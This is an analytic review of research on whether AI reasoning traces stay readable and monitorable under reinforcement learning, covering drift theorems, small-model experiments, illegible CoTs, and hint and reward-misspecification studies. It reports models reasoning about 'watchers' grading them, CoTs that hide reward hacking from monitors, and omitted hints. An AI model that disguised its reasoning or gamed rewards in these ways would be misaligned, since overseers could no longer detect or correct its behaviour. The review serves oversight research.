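The first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. Sullivan and Koller model an RLVR run as any sequence of versions of a model in which the average reward never falls. They then imagine a model that responds to every prompt with the CoT a person would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Its reward is as high as possible, since the reward depends only on the answer. They blend the starting model with this imaginary one, giving the imaginary one more and more weight. The reward never falls, so the sequence counts as an RLVR run, and its drift grows past any limit. In this case high drift does come with unreadable text, because the imaginary model is defined to write it.

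The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning can move a model only a limited distance from human language. Here, a training run is a sequence of model versions whose average prediction error on the worked examples never rises. This error covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so the examples' wording cannot become much less probable under the model than it was at the start. Because the examples are also a fixed distance from human language, the model's own distance from it is bounded.

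The cap may be very high because one of its factors is the largest ratio, over all possible texts, of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the examples. This ratio can be extremely large for texts hundreds of tokens long. The theorem also holds for any fixed set of examples, even garbled ones, and training on those would teach a model to write garbled text.

Neither theorem predicts how much a model will drift in practice. The sequence in the first proof is one that RLVR could reward, but a real training algorithm has no particular reason to follow it. Sullivan and Koller say so themselves, and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the base model. (They also prove that a limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, which concerns premise 5.)

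Their explanation of when drift occurs is therefore a hypothesis, separate from the proofs. They propose that RLVR sharpens existing behaviour and leaves the wording mostly unchanged if the base model can already solve a task, but has to find new behaviour if it can't. New ways of writing can arise along with that behaviour because the reward doesn't depend on the wording.

### Small models and schoolroom arithmetic

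Sullivan and Koller tested the hypothesis on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. They used three small base models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. The problems are easy for current large models but hard for these small ones, so they could stand in for a novel task. The researchers trained each model with RLVR and separately with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds per method, for 30 runs in all.

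Sullivan and Koller first worked out which models needed new behaviour. An untrained base model often answers the question, then invents another and answers that too. The grading program scored only the last answer, so the researchers also counted how often the first one was right. By the sum of the two figures, Qwen already solved 61% of the problems before training. About two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama started at 8% and Gemma at 3%, so the researchers concluded that these two had to discover new behaviour.

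To measure drift, they cut each CoT off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models read each fragment without the question and predicted the writer's answer. One sample CoT includes "Sarah spends 3 × $4 = $12 on notebooks", then adds $4 for pens. A reader can guess the answer, 16, once about 60% of the text is visible. Readers got credit for matching the writer's answer even when that answer was wrong. In a second version, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

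The last two columns of the table compare the readers' success on CoTs from RLVR and from supervised fine-tuning. Each number is the area under the curve of the difference across the cut-off points, and a negative number means that the CoTs from RLVR were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sibling runs |
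|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

As the hypothesis predicts, RLVR made the CoTs of Llama and Gemma harder to follow, but not those of Qwen. Differences in accuracy do not fully explain this pattern, because it persisted when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. In that comparison, the differences for outside readers were −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and +0.01 for Qwen.

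The drift is fairly mild. Asked what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100, a Llama model trained with RLVR wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100 and mentioned the cost of the grooming only at the end. Another CoT, about a girl with 2 fewer jewels than someone who has 25, says "2 - 25 = 23", which puts the numbers in the order of the English phrase. A person can follow both with a little effort. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models never became as illegible as some large ones.

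### What the experiment leaves open

It is doubtful that the task was novel for Llama and Gemma. As in the dispute over sharpening, low accuracy on single answers does not show that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem 8% of the time has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and the RLVR runs sampled 64 or 128 answers per problem because the base models succeeded so rarely. Training may have sharpened an existing ability here too, by making rare successes more frequent.

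The comparison also uses just three models, only one of which could already do the task. Qwen differs from the other two in size, training data and starting accuracy, and any of these might explain why its CoTs stayed readable. A better test would use the same model on tasks that vary in novelty. Sullivan and Koller plan to add more datasets.

Guessing an answer from a fragment also measures both legibility and coverage. A reader will do worse if the writer puts the decisive calculation near the end or omits numbers given in the question. In one pair of CoTs about DVD sales, both in plain English, the fine-tuned model starts multiplying in its first line, while the model trained with RLVR first restates the number of customers. The readers were also small models that a modern monitor would easily outperform.

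Even if the hypothesis is right, more novelty does not necessarily cause more drift. Gemma drifted less than Llama, although the problems were harder for it. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that a model that almost never succeeds gets little reward to learn from, so its parameters barely change. If they are right, drift would be greatest on tasks that a model can only just solve.

There is a more basic problem with premise 2. GSM8K problems require adding, multiplying and taking percentages, which must be among the most common procedures in training data. If RLVR changed how Llama and Gemma wrote about these procedures, then a model's wording can drift even when the procedure is familiar. The experiment therefore supports a link between drift and tasks that are hard for the model being trained, but not the stronger claim that models keep their old wording when they use old methods.

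For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs of the same model predicted one another less accurately than the fine-tuned runs did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RLVR run drifted in its own way, since runs that had drifted in the same direction should have interpreted one another's CoTs well. But the fine-tuned runs had all learned to imitate the same worked solutions, so we would expect them to do well at this. The RLVR runs may also be worse at interpreting CoTs in general. Comparing how well each run interprets its own CoTs and those of other runs of the same model would help to distinguish this from separate drift.

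Some independent evidence supports the idea that worked examples keep reasoning readable. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's CoT affected its answer and whether an outside reader could reach the same answer from the CoT, and tracked both through RLVR. RLVR alone did not reliably improve either property, but both improved during RLVR when the model had first been trained with supervised learning on expert reasoning.

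### Garbled reasoning in larger models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for the same problem in 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then returned to coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible. Larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility fell as questions got harder. When Jose cut off the reasoning once it reached a threshold of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were using text people could not read.

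These findings would be important for premise 4, but part of the evidence has since not held up. Because R1 is an open model, many companies host copies of it, and Jose's requests went to the host Targon. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, reran the experiment with another host, Novita. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual multiple-choice options. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the CoTs, giving higher scores to less legible text.

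| Host | Average illegibility | CoTs scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. Novita's answers were more accurate than Targon's, and its CoTs were more legible. On the questions where Targon's CoTs had an average illegibility score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is a fault in how Targon ran the model, which would mean that much of the gibberish neither came from RLVR nor helped R1.

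Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also reported that the grader had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. This especially weakens the finding about difficulty, because harder questions need more intricate arguments, which such a grader may mark as illegible even if every word is ordinary. Harder questions also tend to need longer CoTs, which give a faulty host more chances to introduce errors.

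Jose still thinks that the models got some use out of the illegible text, mainly because of the effect of cutting it. But a shortened CoT contains less reasoning of every kind. Unless removing the same amount of readable text would have done less harm, the 53% drop does not show that the garbled part mattered. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall relationship to correctness. Jose points out that illegible reasoning might help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have written instead. Even that would be a problem for an overseer, since the model would be using text that the monitor could not use.

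### "Watchers", "illusions" and "Redwood"

The best-documented odd wording comes from OpenAI's models and does not depend on an outside host. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has read many raw CoTs that OpenAI does not show to users. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Schoen described words that became far more common during training, including "illusions", "vantage", "disclaim" and "marinade". They began at about their rate in 2017 web text. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the unintelligibility is ours* cites a figure from Schoen's earlier work that, by the end of training, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in CoTs on GPQA as on the web.

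Schoen estimates that these words make sense about a third of the time. "Illusions" can mean roughly what it means in English, a false appearance, but the model also wrote "disclaim illusions" with no context to explain it. Schoen and colleagues first tried to compile a dictionary but gave up because the meanings depended too much on context.

Other words are harder to notice because they look normal. In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced the model o3, before any safety training. Their article, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracks the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more, and more often to mean whoever might be grading or overseeing it from outside the task. In an example from the interview, a "watcher"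 at first might be a program within the task that checks the answer, but later the model wrote about watchers who might judge its answers as a whole. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a real AI safety group, for almost anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these shifts. A monitor that took "watchers" in its ordinary sense could follow every sentence and still miss that the model was reasoning about its overseers. A grader that looks for garbled text would rate this CoT as fully legible, even though it would mislead a reader.

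Odd wording also appears in newer models. Companies usually show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders seldom see this wording. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov et al., 2026) describes a way to extract the full CoTs from commercial models, and Sullivan and Koller cite it as further evidence of text that people cannot read. Schoen, who reviewed the published examples, noticed that "let's craft", a favourite phrase of o3's, had persisted across several generations of models. In some of the newer CoTs, sentences break off before the last word, leaving only a space and quotation marks. "Gloom" seems to be used as the opposite of "mania", which can mean something positive. These examples were selected, so we cannot tell from them how common such writing is.

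None of this work compares novel tasks with familiar ones. It shows that models acquire odd wording during reinforcement learning, as premise 4 predicts, but not that novelty is the cause. One result is some evidence against novelty as the cause, because the odd words were more frequent on GPQA, a set of exam questions with known answers, than in the unusual situations Apollo invented to test for deception. Models apparently carry vocabulary they picked up in training over to other tasks. An overseer may therefore see odd wording even in routine work, because how a model writes depends on what it was trained on as well as on the task.

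### Shorthand, habit or noise

How worrying these texts are depends on why models write them. They might be shorthand that lets the model reason better or in fewer tokens. They might be habits that training neither directly rewarded nor discouraged. Or they might be noise, produced when the model gets stuck or the computer runs it incorrectly.

If odd wording is shorthand, it should use fewer tokens. *The unintelligibility is ours* tested this with DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers penalised long chains of thought. When the model worked through puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it began to clip its sentences and abbreviate the names. The abbreviations looked efficient but did not reduce the token count. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two, and restoring the full words in one abbreviated passage cut it from 92 tokens to 89.

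According to the essay, the model was imitating notes people write for themselves. The essay's best evidence is a CoT in which a model wrote the Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with a wrong last character that is pronounced the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from text that people had typed.

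If that is right, some strange-looking reasoning is not novel, because the model copied its wording from people's rough notes, which are hard for anyone except their author to read. This is another problem for premise 2, since wording can be common in the training data and still be unfamiliar to the person or model monitoring it.

Repeating a word saves no tokens, so abbreviation does not explain a phrase like "disclaim disclaim". Schoen thinks that o3's reasoning contained a lot of unnecessary text. The model often copied out the whole question, though the question was already in front of it, and no part of its training pushed the language back towards standard English. Words that happened to become frequent could stay, and the model sometimes found a use for them. Schoen puts the result somewhere between noise and a hidden code, but closer to noise. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable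 or Causally Important Reasoning* offers a possible reason why such text survives. On tasks where, after training, the CoTs had little influence on the answer and did not lead a reader to it, models trained to answer without any reasoning improved about as much. Reasoning that contributes so little to the answer can change without affecting the reward.

The endless repetitions seem to have a separate cause. In the discussion below the essay, Schoen reports that they came largely from o3's later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on CoTs. Before that stage, words had already shifted in meaning, but the model repeated itself much less. This does not fit well with the simple view that reinforcement learning makes a model's language drift and worked examples keep it stable. It is consistent with the second theorem, which allows drift up to a limit, but it shows that the limit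 guarantees little.

So the three explanations probably apply to different texts. R1's gibberish on Targon was mostly noise. DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations imitated shorthand. "Watchers" had a fairly steady meaning and was useful to o3 at least as a label, while "illusions" looks more like a habit that only occasionally meant something.

In the same discussion, nostalgebraist and Schoen also disagree about whether drift is normal. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's CoTs are much stranger than anyone else's, including those of models that are more capable than o3 and have probably had more reinforcement learning. That would make drift a quirk of OpenAI's training. Schoen replies that other companies may have trained their CoTs to be readable, deliberately or not. For example, nostalgebraist reports that Anthropic has said it trained the CoTs of earlier Claude models directly, and that later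 ones started from their predecessors' reasoning. Jose's finding that Claude was more legible therefore doesn't show how Claude would have written without this training.

But nostalgebraist objects that if hidden training can explain away every readable CoT, no observation could count against Schoen's view. The objection is fair, and it applies to both sides. Unless companies disclose how they train the CoT, comparing their models cannot show whether drift is the default. Following one model through a known stage of training gives more useful evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this with o3 and found that meanings drifted.

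### Whether an AI monitor can still read it

Most monitors are AI models, so they may be able to read text that a person can't. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had models rewrite texts in BabelTele, a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols and names that isn't meant to be readable for people. Standard language models assigned far lower probability to the result than to ordinary text or a normal summary. Yet models could still answer questions about it and recover details. They needed a prompt but no special training.

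This is encouraging for monitoring, but interpretations of a drifted CoT are harder to check. BabelTele starts from an ordinary text, so researchers can check whether a reader has recovered its content, while a drifted CoT has no original to compare it with. If a monitor interprets "illusions" as deception in one sentence and as meaningless in the next, its overseers can't easily tell whether it is right. Schoen's team had this problem with human readers too. When they wanted to show that a model had misbehaved on purpose, the wording was always ambiguous enough for someone to argue that the model had only been confused.

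A monitor from the same family as the model might still have trouble following its reasoning, even if the two share a vocabulary. In Sullivan and Koller's sibling runs, even models with the same starting point and training data did not read each other especially well. Those models were very small, though, and Qwen's siblings read each other better after RLVR than after fine-tuning.

Overseers also have reason to use a monitor weaker than the model it watches, because running a second copy of the strongest model on every CoT is expensive. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how well such a pairing works in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using CoTs from 12 models. The CoTs of the best-performing models were the least helpful to weaker readers. Odd vocabulary could explain this, but a strong model can also lose a weaker reader in ordinary English by skipping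 steps that it does not need to write down.

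## Measured monitorability on easier and harder tasks

Odd wording is a problem for an overseer only if it leads a monitor to wrong answers. Monitorability tests score those answers directly, so researchers can compare results across tasks or stages of training. If novel reasoning is harder to monitor, scores should be lower on tasks that require it, but most studies have compared tasks by difficulty rather than novelty.

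Anthropic published an early comparison, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in 2025. Chen, Benton and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions than on easier ones.

The familiarity hypothesis would predict this if the harder questions needed less familiar reasoning. But the results of hint tests depend on how the tests are designed and graded. Across all questions, R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases, compared with 75% in a similar test in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as a mention, and possible updates to R1. When two automated methods graded the same 10,276 answers from 12 models, one found a mention in 70% of them and the other in 83%. Chen and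 colleagues used the same kinds of hint throughout, but their easy and hard questions came from different exams, which differ in more than difficulty.

### Two small models during training

Xiong and colleagues followed two models through RLVR training, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They trained separate copies of each for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction following. Instruction-following tasks set conditions that a program can check, such as a word the reply must include. Other copies trained on all four kinds of data, or on all except instruction following. The reward depended mostly on the answer and slightly on its format, and did not depend on whether the model mentioned a hint.

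Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, part of leaked grading code, or information the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. A monitor model judged whether the hint had influenced the response. The table gives the change in g-mean² (the monitor's true positive rate times its true negative rate), averaged over both models on tests of code, science, medicine and general knowledge.

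| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and later training on mathematics reversed some of it. The early figure is the best of several measurements, so luck probably inflates it. The later change is measured from that peak, so the small loss for mathematics may be partly an illusion. The differences between kinds of training data are harder to explain this way. Science training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's scores even on science questions, and significantly lowered them on code and on a test of whether models deliberately underperform.

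Instruction-following data also helped when it was used last. Xiong and colleagues trained copies for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone. The highest score for Qwen3-4B was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the copy trained without instruction-following data. For the DeepSeek model, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42.

Greater skill did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. Most copies kept improving at their tasks after monitorability had levelled off. On mathematics, better performance was associated with higher monitorability in the DeepSeek model and with lower monitorability in Qwen3-4B. Instruction-following training made the DeepSeek model easier to monitor but substantially worse at its tasks.

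### More predictable patterns

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains partly to sharpening. As RLVR makes successful attempts more probable, the model settles into fewer and more predictable patterns of reasoning, which may be easier to monitor. They measured predictability by entropy. At each position in the text it is

H = −Σ_*v* *p*(*v*) · ln *p*(*v*),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v*. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.33, and if the model is certain, it is 0. The researchers averaged this over whole responses and compared versions of each model saved during training. In most tests, the versions with lower entropy were easier to monitor. For the DeepSeek model on medical exam questions, the correlation was about −0.82.

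This is some of the best support for the familiarity hypothesis in the monitorability tests. If training only sharpens what the base model could already do, then monitoring improved as the model relied more on patterns it already had. But entropy measures how predictable the text is to the model that writes it. A model that always used the same private code could have very low entropy and still be impossible for a reader to understand. Entropy can also conflict with Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift. A model that always writes "The total is" has zero entropy at that point but infinite drift by their definition. Neither measure establishes whether the wording is familiar to a reader.

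The correlation between entropy and monitorability may not be causal. Both changed during training, and something else about training could have caused both changes. The broadest mixture of data also gave the largest total gain, which would be surprising if only narrow habits mattered.

Xiong and colleagues found another possible cause in the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Monitorability was higher when the CoT and the answer drew more on the prompt, and lower when the answer drew more on the CoT. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that makes more use of the prompt is more likely to mention the hint. This could explain why instruction-following training did so well, since it rewards a model for satisfying every condition in the prompt. If so, part of the gain would be specific to hint tests.

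To check whether the hint scores measure only attention to the prompt, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a CoT and recorded whether the model's answer changed with it. The results agreed well with the hint scores on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but the agreement varied more outside mathematics for the DeepSeek model. The hint scores therefore seem to measure more than attention to the prompt, at least for Qwen3-4B.

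### Harder tests and harder training

Both models were easier to monitor on easier tests. Scores were higher on college science questions than on GPQA, the graduate-level benchmark. They also fell as the puzzles in ZebraLogic grew. These are logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. (Jose had found that legibility also fell with difficulty, though a faulty host and an unreliable grader may explain much of that.)

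The puzzle result is evidence that novelty is not the only cause. Scores fell on larger grids, which take more work, but the solver can still use the same method of eliminating possibilities. Xiong and colleagues suggest that when a model cannot reliably solve a problem, it may use the hint without clearly writing down how it reached the answer.

The scoring may add to the effect, because Xiong and colleagues used the same responses to choose questions and to score them. Suppose a question is so hard that the model ignores the hint and guesses among four options. With four responses to each version of the prompt, the hint appears to work about a third of the time by chance, and the question stays in the test. The monitor then correctly finds no influence, and the question scores 0. This rarely happens on an easy question, because the model gives the right answer almost every time. Some of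 the difference between easy and hard tests could therefore be noise scored as poor monitorability.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the mathematics problems used to train the DeepSeek model. Easy problems had at least 8 correct answers in 16 attempts, and hard ones had between 1 and 8. After 400 training steps, the average monitorability score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones. On mathematics tests, the scores were 0.45, 0.41 and 0.06.

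The model made few correct attempts at the hard problems for training to reinforce, so it learned little. Its accuracy was also much lower than after training on the other sets. Sullivan and Koller gave a similar explanation for why Gemma drifted less than Llama. The low score is thus mainly evidence that training on overly hard problems does not bring the usual gain. It does not show what happens to the CoT when a model learns a new method.

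### Tests that favour harder tasks

On some other measures, the CoT is more informative when the task is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the CoT. They compared the probes with a monitor that read the text so far. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often identify R1's answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA, the probes and the monitor improved together.

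Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two methods became more accurate as the CoT went on. For R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, the harder benchmark. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA. A monitor checking whether the model has settled on an answer would therefore do better on the harder questions.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the written steps affect the answer. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then gave a wrong answer 4% of the time on GSM8K, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Without the inserted errors, its accuracy was 87%, 75% and 58%, respectively. The model's answers depended more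 on what was already written when the tasks were harder for it.

Human reviewers found that the automated grading had exaggerated the last figure. In a random sample of BIG-Bench Hard continuations, they attributed 24% to the error rather than 44%, which was still higher than for the other two sets. A more convincing comparison is limited to altered numbers, which led to wrong answers in 4% of cases on GSM8K and 65% on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. Both tasks use elementary arithmetic, so the CoT can become more important without the procedure becoming less familiar. A Llama model showed a similar pattern. A reasoning model distilled from R1 was much less affected by the errors, and its results tracked difficulty less closely.

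These studies and Xiong and colleagues' work measure different things about the CoT, so their results do not conflict. A hard problem may force a model to write down more of the solution without making it any more likely to mention a hint. The effect of difficulty on monitorability therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect.

Measured monitorability also depends on the monitor's ability. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a panel of language models struggled to judge reasoning about security even though it could see the reference answer. Experts or monitors with better tools might have done better. A hard task can get a low score because the monitor does not understand the subject, even if a specialist would find the CoT clear and complete.

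### Reasoning length, model size and large training runs

Harder tasks usually lead to longer CoTs, and longer CoTs tend to be easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found this across their 24 test environments, and OpenAI summarized their work in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Monitoring also improved when they asked a model a follow-up question about its answer, such as whether it had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new CoT, especially when the original reasoning was short.

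Xiong and colleagues found that scores fell on harder tasks. Scores should have risen if length were all that mattered, so something about difficulty outweighed any benefit from extra text in their tests.

They also found that giving a model more room to reason during training can reduce monitorability, the opposite of the effect of more reasoning at the time of use. When they raised the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although it did slightly better on its tasks. They suspect that the longer limit encouraged rambling and repetition. Guan and colleagues, by contrast, compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort.

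Training a model to write less does not necessarily make it harder to monitor, either. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) shortened the CoTs of three models in three ways and found that monitorability mostly survived, except under very heavy compression. Where it fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the CoT was than the original model's, not on its absolute length. One model's CoTs could be longer than another's and still be much less monitorable. Length also had no consistent relationship with how often a model mentioned hints across the 12 models in Young's study. Matching the number of tokens is therefore not enough to correct for difficulty when comparing hard and easy tasks.

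Model size has a clearer effect in experiments by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same tasks. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But they trained each model only once, and one of the middle models did not fit the trend, so the exact pattern is uncertain. In Young's comparison of models from different companies, the number of parameters used for each token explained only 7% of the variation in how often the models mentioned hints. Differences in training may have hidden any effect of size.

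Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise in much smaller models. But two runs from 2025 are weak evidence about later ones, and OpenAI warned that much more training might still reduce monitorability.

These results are mixed evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. Extended training gives a model more chance to find new behaviour, and monitorability did not clearly fall in the two large runs. But the researchers did not establish whether the models had found any new behaviour, so the runs may mostly have reinforced familiar procedures.

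### Faulty rewards

Training that rewards the wrong thing can also lower monitorability. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained two copies of each of three models on the same prompts, rewarding one copy for doing what the prompt asked and the other for doing something else.

They used three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model had to solve programming problems, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests. A monitor read the CoT and judged whether the model was following the instructions.

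By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards followed the reward instead of the instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the other models. The monitor caught only 18% of these violations. The average g-mean² was 0.13, worse than random guessing. A stronger monitor helped a little on the word-limit and programming tasks, but not on the comparison task, where the CoTs rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

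On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. The CoTs still contributed to the long answers. When the researchers gave them to the original, untrained models, those models also exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases. Long lists of topics in the CoT led to long answers, but a monitor would not necessarily recognise such a list as a sign of misconduct. In some programming runs, the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

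The scores stayed low while violations became more common, rather than starting high and then falling as the word "degrades" in the title might suggest. Faulty rewards could still lower monitorability across a whole training programme if models learn from them more and more behaviour that the CoT does not reveal. None of this requires novel reasoning, since answering a request within a word limit, comparing two responses and solving programming problems are all familiar tasks.

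Yan and Hewitt's results also suggest that hint tests are easier than real oversight. In a hint test, the cause of the behaviour is in the prompt, and the monitor can look for a mention of it in the model's reasoning. In their study, the cause was in the training, so nothing in the prompt pointed to it. The models mostly reasoned about the prompt's contents, which is consistent with the link Xiong and colleagues found between monitorability and attention to the prompt.

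The researchers improved the scores without changing the tasks. They had a language model examine answers and their rewards and guess what the reward favoured. They then trained new copies, adding this guess to half of the training prompts. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms, particularly on the comparison task. The training method can therefore make a large difference to what the CoT reveals, even when the model and task stay the same.

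Reliable grading programs are harder to write for open-ended or unfamiliar tasks than for school arithmetic. If models are less monitorable after learning such tasks, the cause may be faulty grading rather than the novelty of the reasoning.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

None of these studies isolates the effect of novelty. GPQA questions are harder than MMLU questions, lead to different kinds of CoT and probably cover rarer material. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the difficulty of a subject may reflect how often it appears in training data. Comparisons of training methods have a similar problem, because changing the data also changes how often the model succeeds and how reliable its rewards are.

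A better experiment would match problems for difficulty and vary how common their solution method is in the training data. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, are a simple way to do this. A shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png", and a shift of 12 turns it into "omf". The decoding steps are almost the same, but as *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) describes, people in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide hints and spoilers and have no such custom for 12. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers to separate a task's complexity from its frequency in training text. That work studied accuracy, but researchers could use the same design to measure monitorability.

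A model may find the rarer shift harder even when both take the same number of steps, so researchers would need to vary the length of the messages and compare monitorability where the model decodes both shifts with equal accuracy. They would also need to use the same kinds of hint, grading and limits on reasoning length for both. The monitor should receive instructions for both methods, because otherwise a lower score on the rarer one might only mean that the monitor had seen fewer examples of it.

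A stronger version would control the training data. Researchers could invent two procedures, P and Q, and train two copies of a base model, one on many examples of P and few of Q, and the other on the reverse. Suppose the first copy's monitorability is 0.70 on P and 0.50 on Q, while the second copy's is 0.60 on both. P then scores 0.10 higher when it is common than when it is rare, and so does Q. P is also easier to monitor than Q on average, but this doesn't affect the result because each procedure is compared with itself. If the gap of 0.10 remained when accuracy was equal, it would be good evidence that familiarity itself helps. If the gap disappeared, the rare procedure would have been harder to monitor only because the model was worse at it.

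Researchers should test the monitor on more than noticing hints. They could plant an error in the input or give the model a reason to cheat, then test whether the monitor finds it in the CoT. They could also grade the CoT's legibility and coverage to see whether any loss of monitorability comes from strange wording or missing steps.

Even this experiment would test only rare methods. Decoding a shift of 12 is less common than decoding a shift of 13, but it uses the same concepts and ordinary words. To study a method new to the model, researchers would have to keep every description of it out of the training data and then check that the model had discovered it during RLVR. Testing new concepts would be harder, since they would also need a monitor that could understand those concepts.

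## Whether the reasoning has to be written down

Premise 2, that models write reused procedures in wording readers already know, assumes that models write these procedures down at all. A child learning to multiply works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, often on paper, while an adult just says 56. If practice changes language models in the same way, a monitor will see every step of a procedure that is unfamiliar to the model, but only the result of a well-practiced one. Familiar reasoning would then be harder to monitor than novel reasoning, the opposite of what the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

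### What fits into one pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through the stack once. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass, however much each layer can do.

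Suppose a network with 60 layers has to start with 2, square it, add 9 and keep the last two digits, then do the same to each result until it has done it twelve times. The numbers are 13, 78, 93, 58, 73, 38, 53, 18, 33, 98, 13 and 78. If each step needs 10 layers, one pass gets the network to the sixth number, 38, and it can only guess the twelfth.

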